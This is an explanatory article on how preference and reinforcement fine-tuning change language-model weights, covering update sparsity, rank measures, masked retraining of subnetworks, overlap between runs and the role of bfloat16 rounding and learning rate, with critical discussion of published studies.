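# Sparse, low-rank and localized weight changes from preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

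## How fine-tuning changes weights, and how the change is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Training adjusts these numbers step by step. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further, on much less data, to follow instructions, decline certain requests or work through mathematics problems. Preference fine-tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning usually come last, and they seem to change the weights very little even though they change the model's behaviour a great deal.

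Fine-tuning visibly changes a model's behaviour. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on example answers and then on human rankings of answers. Human evaluators preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how far the weights of publicly released models moved at each stage of training, as a fraction of their overall size. Long stretches of pretraining moved them by about 37%, supervised fine-tuning by about 15%, and the preference and reinforcement stages by roughly 0.1%.

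A model whose weights barely change in fine-tuning may retain all its pretrained abilities, including the unwanted ones, but these percentages alone don't prove it. A change can be small in several unrelated senses, and researchers have used most of them.

### The training stages

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss but trains the model on example answers to prompts. Given a prompt x, the model assigns an answer y the probability π(y|x), which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. SFT minimises −log π(y|x), averaged over the examples. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts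 for this stage, with answers written by hired contractors.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to a prompt instead of learning from example answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the loss as −A(x,y) log π(y|x), averaged over answers the model has just sampled. The advantage, A, is the answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The SFT loss has the same form, but it omits A and is averaged over example answers.

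The reward can come from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues trained one on human rankings. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic checker, which might test whether the final number in a mathematics answer is correct.

The answers come from the model being trained, so they are in-distribution, meaning that the current model would be likely to produce them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that a fixed set of training answers can also be close to in-distribution if developers first run SFT on the same data.

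A model that pursues reward alone may drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settle on a single high-scoring answer. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy from before the stage began. The training objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right)$$

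where r is the reward, π_θ the model in training, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over answers drawn from the model in training. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is then about 0.37. If the average runs over the reference model's choices instead, it is about 0.51, so the order of the two models matters.

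In practice the penalty applies token by token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compares the two training methods, used a β of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for its largest reward models. Some reinforcement runs, such as those by Shenfeld and colleagues, have no such penalty.

Preference fine-tuning starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which a person or another model has marked one as better. The older route trains a reward model on the pairs and then runs reinforcement fine-tuning against it. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, both steps collapse into one. The derivation begins with the objective above. Its exact solution is known: the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving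 that equation for r expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a rescaling term that nobody can compute in practice. But that term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In the difference between two answers' rewards it cancels, and a standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only the difference. The result is a loss that developers can minimise directly:

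$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The logistic function σ maps their scaled difference to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly. A low probability gives a high loss. Before the first update, the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to about 0.63. With a larger β, smaller shifts lower the loss by the same amount, which keeps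 the model nearer to the reference.

This loss gives more weight in each training step to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls faster.

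### Ways to describe a weight update

The weight update ΔW is the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights, entry by entry. The base model is whichever model the stage under study started from. For DPO, that is usually a model that has already been through SFT, so a small DPO update does not mean the finished model is close to the pretrained one.

The simplest measure of ΔW is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing it by the norm of the starting weights gives the percentages that Shiromani reported. Cosine similarity compares directions, and is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When it compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, it is insensitive to the change. An update at right angles to the starting weights can have 14% of their norm, about what SFT produced in Shiromani's measurements, and still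 leave the cosine at 0.99. Cosine similarity is more informative for comparing two updates. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging reinforcement-trained models, uses it to compare the updates of two such models layer by layer.

Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after training. Mukherjee and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

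where θ⁰ and θ¹ are the weights before and after, n is their number, and the double bars with a zero count the entries that are not zero. The subnetwork is the rest, the weights that did change. A sparse update does not make a sparse model: if most weights were nonzero before, most still are.

Studies use different tolerances to decide whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.1% of its own value. A weight of 0.001 that moves by 0.000009 is therefore unchanged under the first rule but changed under the second, since it moved by 0.9%. The reverse is true of a weight of 0.1 that moves by 0.00005, or 0.05%. The number format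 also matters, because bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which most large models are stored, keeps only two to three significant digits and can round a small change away.

The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions in it. All rows of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single row. At full rank, no row is a combination of the others. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, each with a strength called its singular value. For a weight matrix, the rank-one matrices with the largest singular values give its principal directions, in which it acts most strongly.

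Sparsity and low rank are independent properties of a weight update. In a matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an update that changes only the diagonal entries touches 0.1% of the matrix but has full rank, since each row has its one nonzero entry in a different column. An update that adds the same number to every entry changes the whole matrix but has rank one. LoRA, a popular method that forces the update to have low rank, usually changes every entry of the matrices it is applied to. Scattered changes to just a few percent of a large matrix's entries almost always produce a full-rank update.

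Strict rank is of limited use on real updates because it counts the weakest direction as much as the strongest. Researchers therefore use effective rank, which counts the directions that carry most of an update's size, but there is no single formula for it. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared five measures on the same updates and found that they disagree widely. A made-up 100 by 100 update with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 shows why. The table gives the five measures for this matrix, as percentages of full rank. It also gives them for a real SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B (a small pretrained model from Alibaba), averaged over the model's 168 attention and MLP matrices, and for pure noise, which is the difference between two random initialisations of the same network. "Energy" means the sum of squared singular values.

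| Measure | What it counts | Invented case | SFT update | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 100 | 97 | 99.6 |
| Entropy effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares | 88 | 82 | 93 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 81 | 54 | 72 |
| Participation ratio | one divided by the sum of squared energy shares | 4 | 38 | 75 |
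| Stable rank | total energy divided by the strongest direction's energy | 2 | 10 | 44 |

The SFT update is nearly indistinguishable from noise by the first measure but 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by the last. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The phrase "nearly full rank" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used and what its value would be for noise.

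Finally, any of these quantities can be computed separately for each weight matrix to show where the changes are located. A network has dozens of layers, each with several weight matrices. A whole-model figure of 80% unchanged weights could mean that four in five layers did not change or that a fifth of the weights changed in every layer.

### What happens inside the network

Connecting a weight update with behaviour requires some idea of what the weights do. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, and the final state determines the next-token probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described transformers this way, and most later work on the internals of language models relies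 on that description.

A layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position alone. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write the MLP's output as a sum

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$$

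in which σ now stands for the layer's activation function. Each neuron i has a fixed value vector **v**_i, which it adds to the residual stream, and a fixed key vector **k**_i, which determines how strongly. The more closely the incoming vector **x** matches the key, the larger the activation m_i. In GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model with 24 layers, each MLP has 4,096 such neurons. Fine-tuning can thus silence a neuron without touching its value vector, by altering what arrives at its key.

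A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether some property can be predicted from them. Lee and colleagues trained one on GPT-2's residual stream using 561,808 online comments, and it classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 94% accuracy. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

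Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The results hold only for the kind of prompts tested. Patching one activation at a time can also miss effects that depend on several activations together, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for idealised networks.

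Pruning removes weights, usually by setting them to zero, to find out which ones a behaviour needs. Researchers can prune the model itself or only its update. Shiromani pruned a reinforcement update of OLMo-2-1B, an openly released model, by keeping a random 1% of the update's entries and multiplying them by 100 to compensate. The KL divergence between the outputs of the pruned and fully fine-tuned models was 22% of the divergence between the models before and after the full update. Keeping a random 10% of the entries reduced this to 2%.

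### Small weights, small activations, small behaviour

A fine-tuned model can differ from its base model in its weights, in the activations those weights produce on a given text, and in its behaviour. The two models can be similar in one of these respects and very different in another.

Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a neuron's activation if they push in the same direction. Suppose a neuron reads 1,024 numbers, each either 1 or -1, and training shifts each of its weights by 0.001. If each shift has the same sign as the number it multiplies, the neuron's total input changes by about 1, but if the signs of the shifts are random, it typically changes by about 0.03. The update has the same norm in both cases. Lee and colleagues saw small changes accumulate this way when they used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic. Every weight matrix kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with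 its original, while the average toxicity score of the outputs fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

To measure how much an update's direction matters, Shiromani calculated how much the update changes a model's output probabilities, using KL divergence, and divided that by the effect of random weight changes of equal size. For long stretches of pretraining the ratio was close to 1, so moving the weights by a third of their norm changed the output on most text no more than random movement would. The ratio was about 5 for SFT, roughly 400 to 1,500 for reinforcement stages, and roughly 400 to 23,000 for DPO. Part of this gap reflects distance, because the ratio falls as SFT and DPO runs move further from their starting point. In controlled runs on one small model, at an equal distance of about a thousandth of the weights' norm, DPO's ratio was only two to four times SFT's.

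Altaf added a random update, the same size as a real fine-tuning update, to a model that solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy fell to 5%, but the effective rank of its weight matrices hardly changed.

The size of a change in activations is also an unreliable guide to the size of the change in behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention heads that do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a large internal change had a reduced effect on the output. Conversely, when two next tokens are almost equally probable, a slight internal change can switch which one the model chooses, and the rest of its output depends on that choice.

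The measured change in a model's behaviour depends on whether single tokens or whole answers are compared. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement fine-tuning with verifiable rewards. On text that the fine-tuned models had written, the next-token probabilities before and after training were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for the first version and more than 83% for the second. Yet accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 8% to about 26% for the first version and about 45% for the second.

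The team then let the pretrained model write the answers, but used a token from the more conservative of the two fine-tuned models wherever that model and the pretrained one disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the text, recovered the fine-tuned model's full gain. Replacing about 29 of the fine-tuned model's tokens with the pretrained model's choices erased the gain. These results are good evidence that the gain depends on few token choices, but weaker evidence that the pretrained model was nearly able to make those choices itself, since the fine-tuned model had to run throughout to identify where to replace tokens and to supply them.

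How much a model's outputs change on the trained task partly predicts how much it forgets about other tasks, but the strength of this relationship has varied across experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier on one task and compared measures for predicting how much it forgot about another. KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%, and measures of activation change explained 52% to 55%. In some runs the weights changed a lot with little forgetting, and in others the reverse happened. In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) ran a similar comparison on other language models and tasks and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, or a little over a quarter of the variation.

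## The finding that reinforcement fine-tuning updates a small subnetwork

In full fine-tuning, every weight of the model can change. Mukherjee and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) counted how many weights do change in preference and reinforcement fine-tuning, and found that between 5% and 30% did in most of the models they examined. They then trained that small subnetwork on its own, compared the subnetworks of different runs and investigated why so few weights change. The count has held up well, but several of the conclusions need qualifying.

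Mukherjee and colleagues use "reinforcement learning" broadly, to cover seven training methods. Only three of them (PPO, GRPO and PRIME) train the model on answers it has just written. The other four (DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO) are preference fine-tuning methods, which learned from a fixed set of answers in the models they examined. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad instead of from pairs, SimPO is a variant of DPO without the reference model, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss so that developers can skip the separate SFT stage.

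### Counts from public models

To count the changed weights, Mukherjee and colleagues took pairs of models that developers had published from before and after a training stage, and subtracted one set of weights from the other. The table gives the update sparsity, or share of unchanged weights, at their usual tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and, where available, at 10⁻⁸, which is close to exact equality.

| Method | Fine-tuned model | Starting point | Unchanged at 10⁻⁵ (%) | Unchanged at 10⁻⁸ (%) |
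|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | SFT model | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | SFT model | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | SFT model | 96.0 | 71.8 |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | SFT model | 81.2 | – |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | SFT model | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B (beta) | pretrained model | 76.9 | 73.2 |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd 7B | SFT model | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | instruction-tuned model | 68.5 | 68.1 |
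| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | pretrained model | 86.0 | – |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | SFT model | 77.0 | 75.3 |

By contrast, only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same in the SFT stages of the two Tulu models and Eurus-2. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers applied reinforcement fine-tuning directly to a pretrained model for more than 8,000 steps, and 86% of the weights still did not change.

The range of 68.5% to 96.0% depends on which models the main table includes. An appendix lists a second ORPO model, Mistral 7B alpha, in which only 53.2% of weights stayed the same. For SimPO, the main table gives 86.5% for a model trained from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3, but the appendix gives 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for the one trained from an SFT model.

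The tolerance matters more for some models than for others. In Eurus 7B, trained with KTO, 28% of the weights changed by the near-exact count but only 4% by the looser one, so six out of seven changes were too small for the looser count to include. In DeepSeekMath the two counts are almost the same. The smallest subnetworks, at about 5% of the model, therefore consist only of the larger changes. Even at the strict tolerance, most weights in most of the models kept their value. Rounding in the bfloat16 format is a large part of the reason so many stored values stay exactly the same.

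Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes in a DPO model and a PRIME model were spread at similar densities across nearly every layer and across every type of weight matrix. The exception was layer normalization, a small set of weights that rescale the residual stream, which hardly changed. Retraining only a few layers would therefore fail to reproduce most of the update.

They also measured the rank of the updates in four models, found averages of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, and concluded that the changed weights, though few, span almost everything the matrices can represent. This is less surprising than it sounds, because scattered changes nearly always have full rank, whatever the training method. The rank also doesn't show whether a few directions account for most of the update's size.

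### Training the subnetwork alone

A small subnetwork would be of limited interest if training also needed the other weights along the way. Some weights might move early in a run, help the rest to settle, and then return to their old values. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by masked retraining:

1. They fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, with every weight free to change.
2. They marked the weights that differed from the starting model at the end. This set of marks is the mask.
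3. They returned to the starting model and trained it again with the same data, settings and number of updates. Before each update they set the gradient (the computed direction of change) to zero for every unmarked weight, so that only the subnetwork could move.
4. They compared the two finished models, weight by weight and on tests.

They did this once with DPO, on Tulu 3 8B, and once with PRIME, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two sets of mathematics problems. Unlike DPO, PRIME trains the model on its own answers and rewards intermediate steps. In the DPO experiment, 94.0% of the weights in the two finished models matched to within 10⁻⁵, compared with 90.5% in the PRIME experiment.

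The masked models did at least as well as the ordinarily trained ones on every test. With DPO, the masked model averaged 41.9% over five reasoning tests, against 40.3% for ordinary training. With PRIME, it solved 72.2% of 500 mathematics problems, against 69.8%. The PRIME difference is only 12 problems, and the sampling error of each score is about two percentage points. One run per condition can't establish that masking improves a model, but it is reasonable evidence that it does little harm.

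The weight comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because agreement outside the subnetwork is guaranteed. The masked model's weights there were frozen at their starting values, and Mukherjee and colleagues chose the subnetwork so that the ordinary model's weights outside it were also at or very near their starting values. They do not report the agreement inside the subnetwork, which is the informative figure, but it can be estimated from their other numbers. If the DPO run left about 81% of weights unchanged, as in the published Tulu model, the 6% of weights that disagreed are about a third of the subnetwork. If the PRIME run resembled the published Eurus-2, the 9.5% that disagreed are about two-fifths of it. By these estimates, most weights in the retrained subnetworks ended within 10⁻⁵ of their values in the ordinary models, but a substantial minority did not.

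Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the two finished models are 100% identical at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. This is hard to judge without knowing how similar the starting and finished models are at the same tolerance, and their appendix gives that comparison only for tolerances up to 10⁻⁵. Agreement can rise quickly as the tolerance loosens. Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the share of unchanged weights rises from 73% to 96% in the Eurus KTO model and from 53% to 81% in the PPO model.

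*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing count for other models. Of three models trained by reinforcement fine-tuning with verifiable rewards, one had 94.2% of its weights within 10⁻⁴ of their starting values, another had 99.99%, and the third, JustRL, had 49.2%. In cases like the first two, a copy of the starting model with no further training would have come close to passing the 100% test. The test can distinguish two runs only if training moves many weights by more than 10⁻⁴, which it doesn't do for most models of this kind.

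### Comparison with the lottery ticket hypothesis

Mukherjee and colleagues present masked retraining as an extension of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. According to that hypothesis, a large untrained network contains a much smaller one, a "winning ticket", that can reach the same performance when trained alone. To find the ticket, researchers train the whole network, prune the least important weights, reset the rest to their initial values and train again, usually repeating the process several times.

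Mukherjee and colleagues list three ways their result differs. Their subnetwork emerges from ordinary training without pruning, it is part of a pretrained model rather than an untrained one, and training it alone yields nearly the same weights as full training, not just the same performance. The estimate above weakens the third difference.

A winning ticket is a small network that works by itself, because the other weights have been removed. In masked retraining, the other weights are frozen but still present, and they do most of the model's computation. This difference matters for interpretation, because the experiment shows only that a small part of the model is enough to adjust its behaviour, not that it is enough to produce that behaviour.

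The word "ticket" also suggests that the subnetwork is special, and that another of the same size would do worse. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test this by repeating the experiment with randomly chosen weights. Yu and colleagues did, for a related method called on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers, as in reinforcement fine-tuning, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token instead of a single reward for the answer. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights and tested it on two years of the AIME mathematics competition. Its accuracy peaked at 35.5% with full training, 35.1% with the mask from the full run, and 32.9% with a random mask of the same size. The starting model scored about 27%, so the random mask still achieved roughly 70% of the gain from full training. In a second experiment, on geometry problems with images, the peaks were 55.7%, 54.2%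 and 52.3%, in the same order. Each experiment used only one random mask.

Random masks did even better in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026). They drew 20 random sets, each containing 1% of the weights of small Qwen models, and trained each set by reinforcement fine-tuning. Nearly all of them matched or exceeded full training, even though any two sets shared only about 1% of their weights. But Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, 100 times higher for the masked runs than for the full ones. Each weight may have to change more when few can change, so Yu and colleagues' random mask may have fallen short because they kept the same settings for all their runs.

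Choosing a good mask does not require a full run. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) selected about 70% of the weights from the starting model alone, and closely reproduced ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning by training only those. Together, these experiments suggest that the subnetwork from a full run is sufficient and somewhat better than a random one at equal settings, but far from the only one that works.

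### Overlap between runs

If fine-tuning picked its subnetwork arbitrarily, the sets of weights changed by two runs from the same starting model would overlap only by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the overlap as the share of one run's changed weights that also changed in the other run. If the second run changed 36.7% of all weights, the overlap expected by chance is 36.7%.

The paper makes three comparisons. The first is between two DPO runs on Tulu 3 8B that differ only in their random seed. The second is between two runs on different data, one using the usual Tulu preference pairs and the other using pairs assembled from correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems. The third is between a DPO model and the published PRIME model, which were trained from the same SFT model but with different seeds, data and methods.

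| What differed | Run 1's changes also in run 2 (%) | By chance (%) | Run 2's changes also in run 1 (%) | By chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 36.7 |
| Data (Tulu, then mathematics) | 26.7 | 14.6 | 67.1 | 36.7 |
| Seed, data and method (DPO, then PRIME) | 59.1 | 23.0 | 33.2 | 12.9 |

The overlap is well above chance every time. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern between a reinforcement-trained model and one trained by on-policy distillation from the same starting point, with overlap shares of 51.8% and 67.5%, about three times the chance level.

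Mukherjee and colleagues infer that the pretrained model has a partly consistent, transferable subnetwork, which developers might identify with a method that needs little compute, such as DPO, and reuse for one that needs more, such as PPO. At least some of the overlap has a simpler explanation, which is that small weights are more likely to change. The chance level assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, but in one of the distilled models, Yu and colleagues found that about 37% of the changed weights were among the smallest tenth of the weights in their matrix. Suppose two runs each change 17% of all weights, with 37% of the changes in that smallest tenth, and are otherwise random. They would share about 31% of their changes instead of 17%. A shared tendency to change small weights can thus nearly double the overlap, even if those weights have no special role in the model's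 behaviour.

Two runs that update the same weights may also change them in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* compared two pairs of reinforcement-trained models, with each pair trained from the same starting model, and found that the updates within a pair were almost at right angles in nearly every layer. Averaging the weights of two such models lowered their accuracy on school mathematics problems, whereas averaging two SFT models raised it.

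Both runs in the seed experiment left 63.3% of weights unchanged, while 81.4% are unchanged in the published Tulu model, which was trained by DPO from the same SFT model. Update sparsity can therefore differ by 18 percentage points between runs with the same method and starting weights. The training settings must account for much of that difference.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) makes nearly the same claims about sparsity, masked retraining and overlap, but it is not an independent replication. Its test scores and overlap percentages match those of Mukherjee and colleagues to the decimal, which separate training runs would not produce. It also mentions further experiments on the KL penalty and gradient clipping without giving their data, and it misnames several of the training methods. Yu and colleagues and *Sparsity Curse*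 better confirm the basic count. Both measured DeepScaleR, a reinforcement-trained model, and found 77% to 78% of its weights unchanged. However, later counts also include SFT models with sparser updates than some reinforcement-trained ones.

### In-distribution data as the explanation

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to in-distribution data. They reason that a model's weights need little adjustment when it trains on answers to which it already assigns a high probability. SFT usually relies on answers from people or other models, which may be quite unlike what the model would write, so it requires broader changes.

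They first checked other possible causes of the sparsity. The KL penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, but it made little difference when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO: 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO has no KL penalty, and its updates are also sparse. They conclude that gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, also has little effect, but they give figures only for the KL penalty. An earlier SFT stage can't be necessary, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had none.

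Short training might also explain the result, since a longer run could change more weights. In 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell during training, then levelled off near 80%. About 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and later returned to their old values, and 20% made up the final subnetwork. Only about 7% of weights changed from one checkpoint to the next. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps as PRIME, yet a similar share of its weights stayed unchanged, which Mukherjee and colleagues take as a sign that duration matters mostly early on. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in size, method and starting point.

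Sparsity seemed to depend on the data rather than the training method. The main evidence comes from swapping the data that the two kinds of training usually use. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by SFT, so the supervised training uses in-distribution data. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, and RAFT++, which repeats the cycle several times, left 69.4% unchanged. In the opposite case, DPO without earlier SFT on the same data left only about 7% unchanged.

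The paper doesn't show that these runs differed only in their data, which weakens the result. Mukherjee and colleagues report a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the masked retraining experiments with both DPO and PRIME, but they give no learning rates for the data comparison, which includes several public models from different developers. A smaller learning rate generally leaves more weights within a fixed tolerance of their starting values, whatever the data. If the SFT runs used larger learning rates than the others, that could explain some or all of the difference.

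Other figures in the paper also fit the explanation poorly. Rejection sampling and RAFT++ both use the model's own answers and start from the same model, yet the shares of weights they leave unchanged differ by 22 percentage points. The ORPO beta model was trained from a pretrained model on a fixed set of answers, with no SFT beforehand, so its data were out-of-distribution by the criterion of Mukherjee and colleagues, yet 76.9% of its weights stayed unchanged. The figures for DPO without SFT are uncertain. For one of the two models, Zephyr 7B, the text gives 6.8% and the table 7.7%. For the other, a Llama model, the table also gives 6.8%, the same as the entry for ordinary SFT in the row above.

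On-policy distillation offers a cleaner test because the model trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement fine-tuning, but gets feedback from a teacher on every token instead of very little feedback on each answer. If scarce feedback caused the sparsity, this should produce a dense update. Yu and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same mathematics prompts, with the same teacher, using either on-policy distillation or SFT on answers the teacher had written. Distillation left 83.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 26.6% unchanged. A sparse update therefore does not require scarce feedback, and the result is as expected if in-distribution data were the cause. But the SFT run made three passes through its data instead of one and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times that of the distillation run.

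## How much of the sparsity comes from number rounding and learning rate

A computer can store a weight only at certain values, so when training moves a weight by less than half the distance to the next value, the stored number stays the same. A tenfold difference in learning rate can therefore change how many weights are altered, even if nothing else differs. Most of the sparsity in reinforcement fine-tuning depends on this rounding. It is less clear whether rounding also explains which weights change, and changes too small to appear after rounding can still matter to the model's behaviour.

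### How rounding hides small changes

A bfloat16 number uses one bit for its sign, eight for its scale (a power of two) and seven for its digits. Seven bits allow 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the spacing grows with the number, from 0.0078 between 1 and 2 to 0.0625 between 8 and 16. A weight near 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where the spacing is about 0.00012. To change the stored value, training has to move the weight by about half that, or 0.00006.

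Reinforcement fine-tuning takes much smaller steps. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical step is also about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a weight near 0.02 needs 21 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. The table gives the same calculation for other weights and for 10⁻⁶, another common learning rate.

| Weight | Spacing of stored values | Steps needed at 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Steps needed at 10⁻⁶ |
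|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 21 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 163 | 489 |

Small steps can add up only if the weights are also stored at higher precision. In mixed-precision training, the usual set-up, the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight, with spacing about 65,000 times finer than bfloat16's. After each step, software rounds the master weights to make a bfloat16 copy, and the model computes with that copy, including when it generates the answers it trains on. Pure bfloat16 training has no master copy, so a step too small to change a bfloat16 weight is lost.

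Step sizes stay close to the learning rate because nearly all developers use the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides a running average of each weight's recent gradients by their typical size, so a weight with a tiny gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that a step cannot exceed ten times the learning rate with one common choice of settings, or about 1.4 times with another. The larger limit allows for a sudden burst of large gradients after a long run of small ones, when Adam's estimate of their typical size lags behind. Even an artificial sequence designed to exploit this lag reached only 6.6 times the learning rate.

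### Changes per step and over a whole run

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on competition mathematics with GRPO, for 400 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. After each step they counted the weights whose bfloat16 value was bit-for-bit unchanged. On average about 99% were unchanged, and the share never fell below 98%. Yet about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, so training updates almost every weight at every step, but most of the updates are too small to show up after rounding to bfloat16.

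The paper's appendix describes these runs as pure bfloat16 training, but the finding also held in a run of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 32-bit master weights. In that run, more than 99.4% of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step.

The sizes of the weights predict most of this sparsity. At the learning rate used for the five models, a typical single step is too small to change the rounded value of a weight larger than about 0.0008, unless earlier steps have already brought the weight close to a rounding boundary. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in these models are larger than that.

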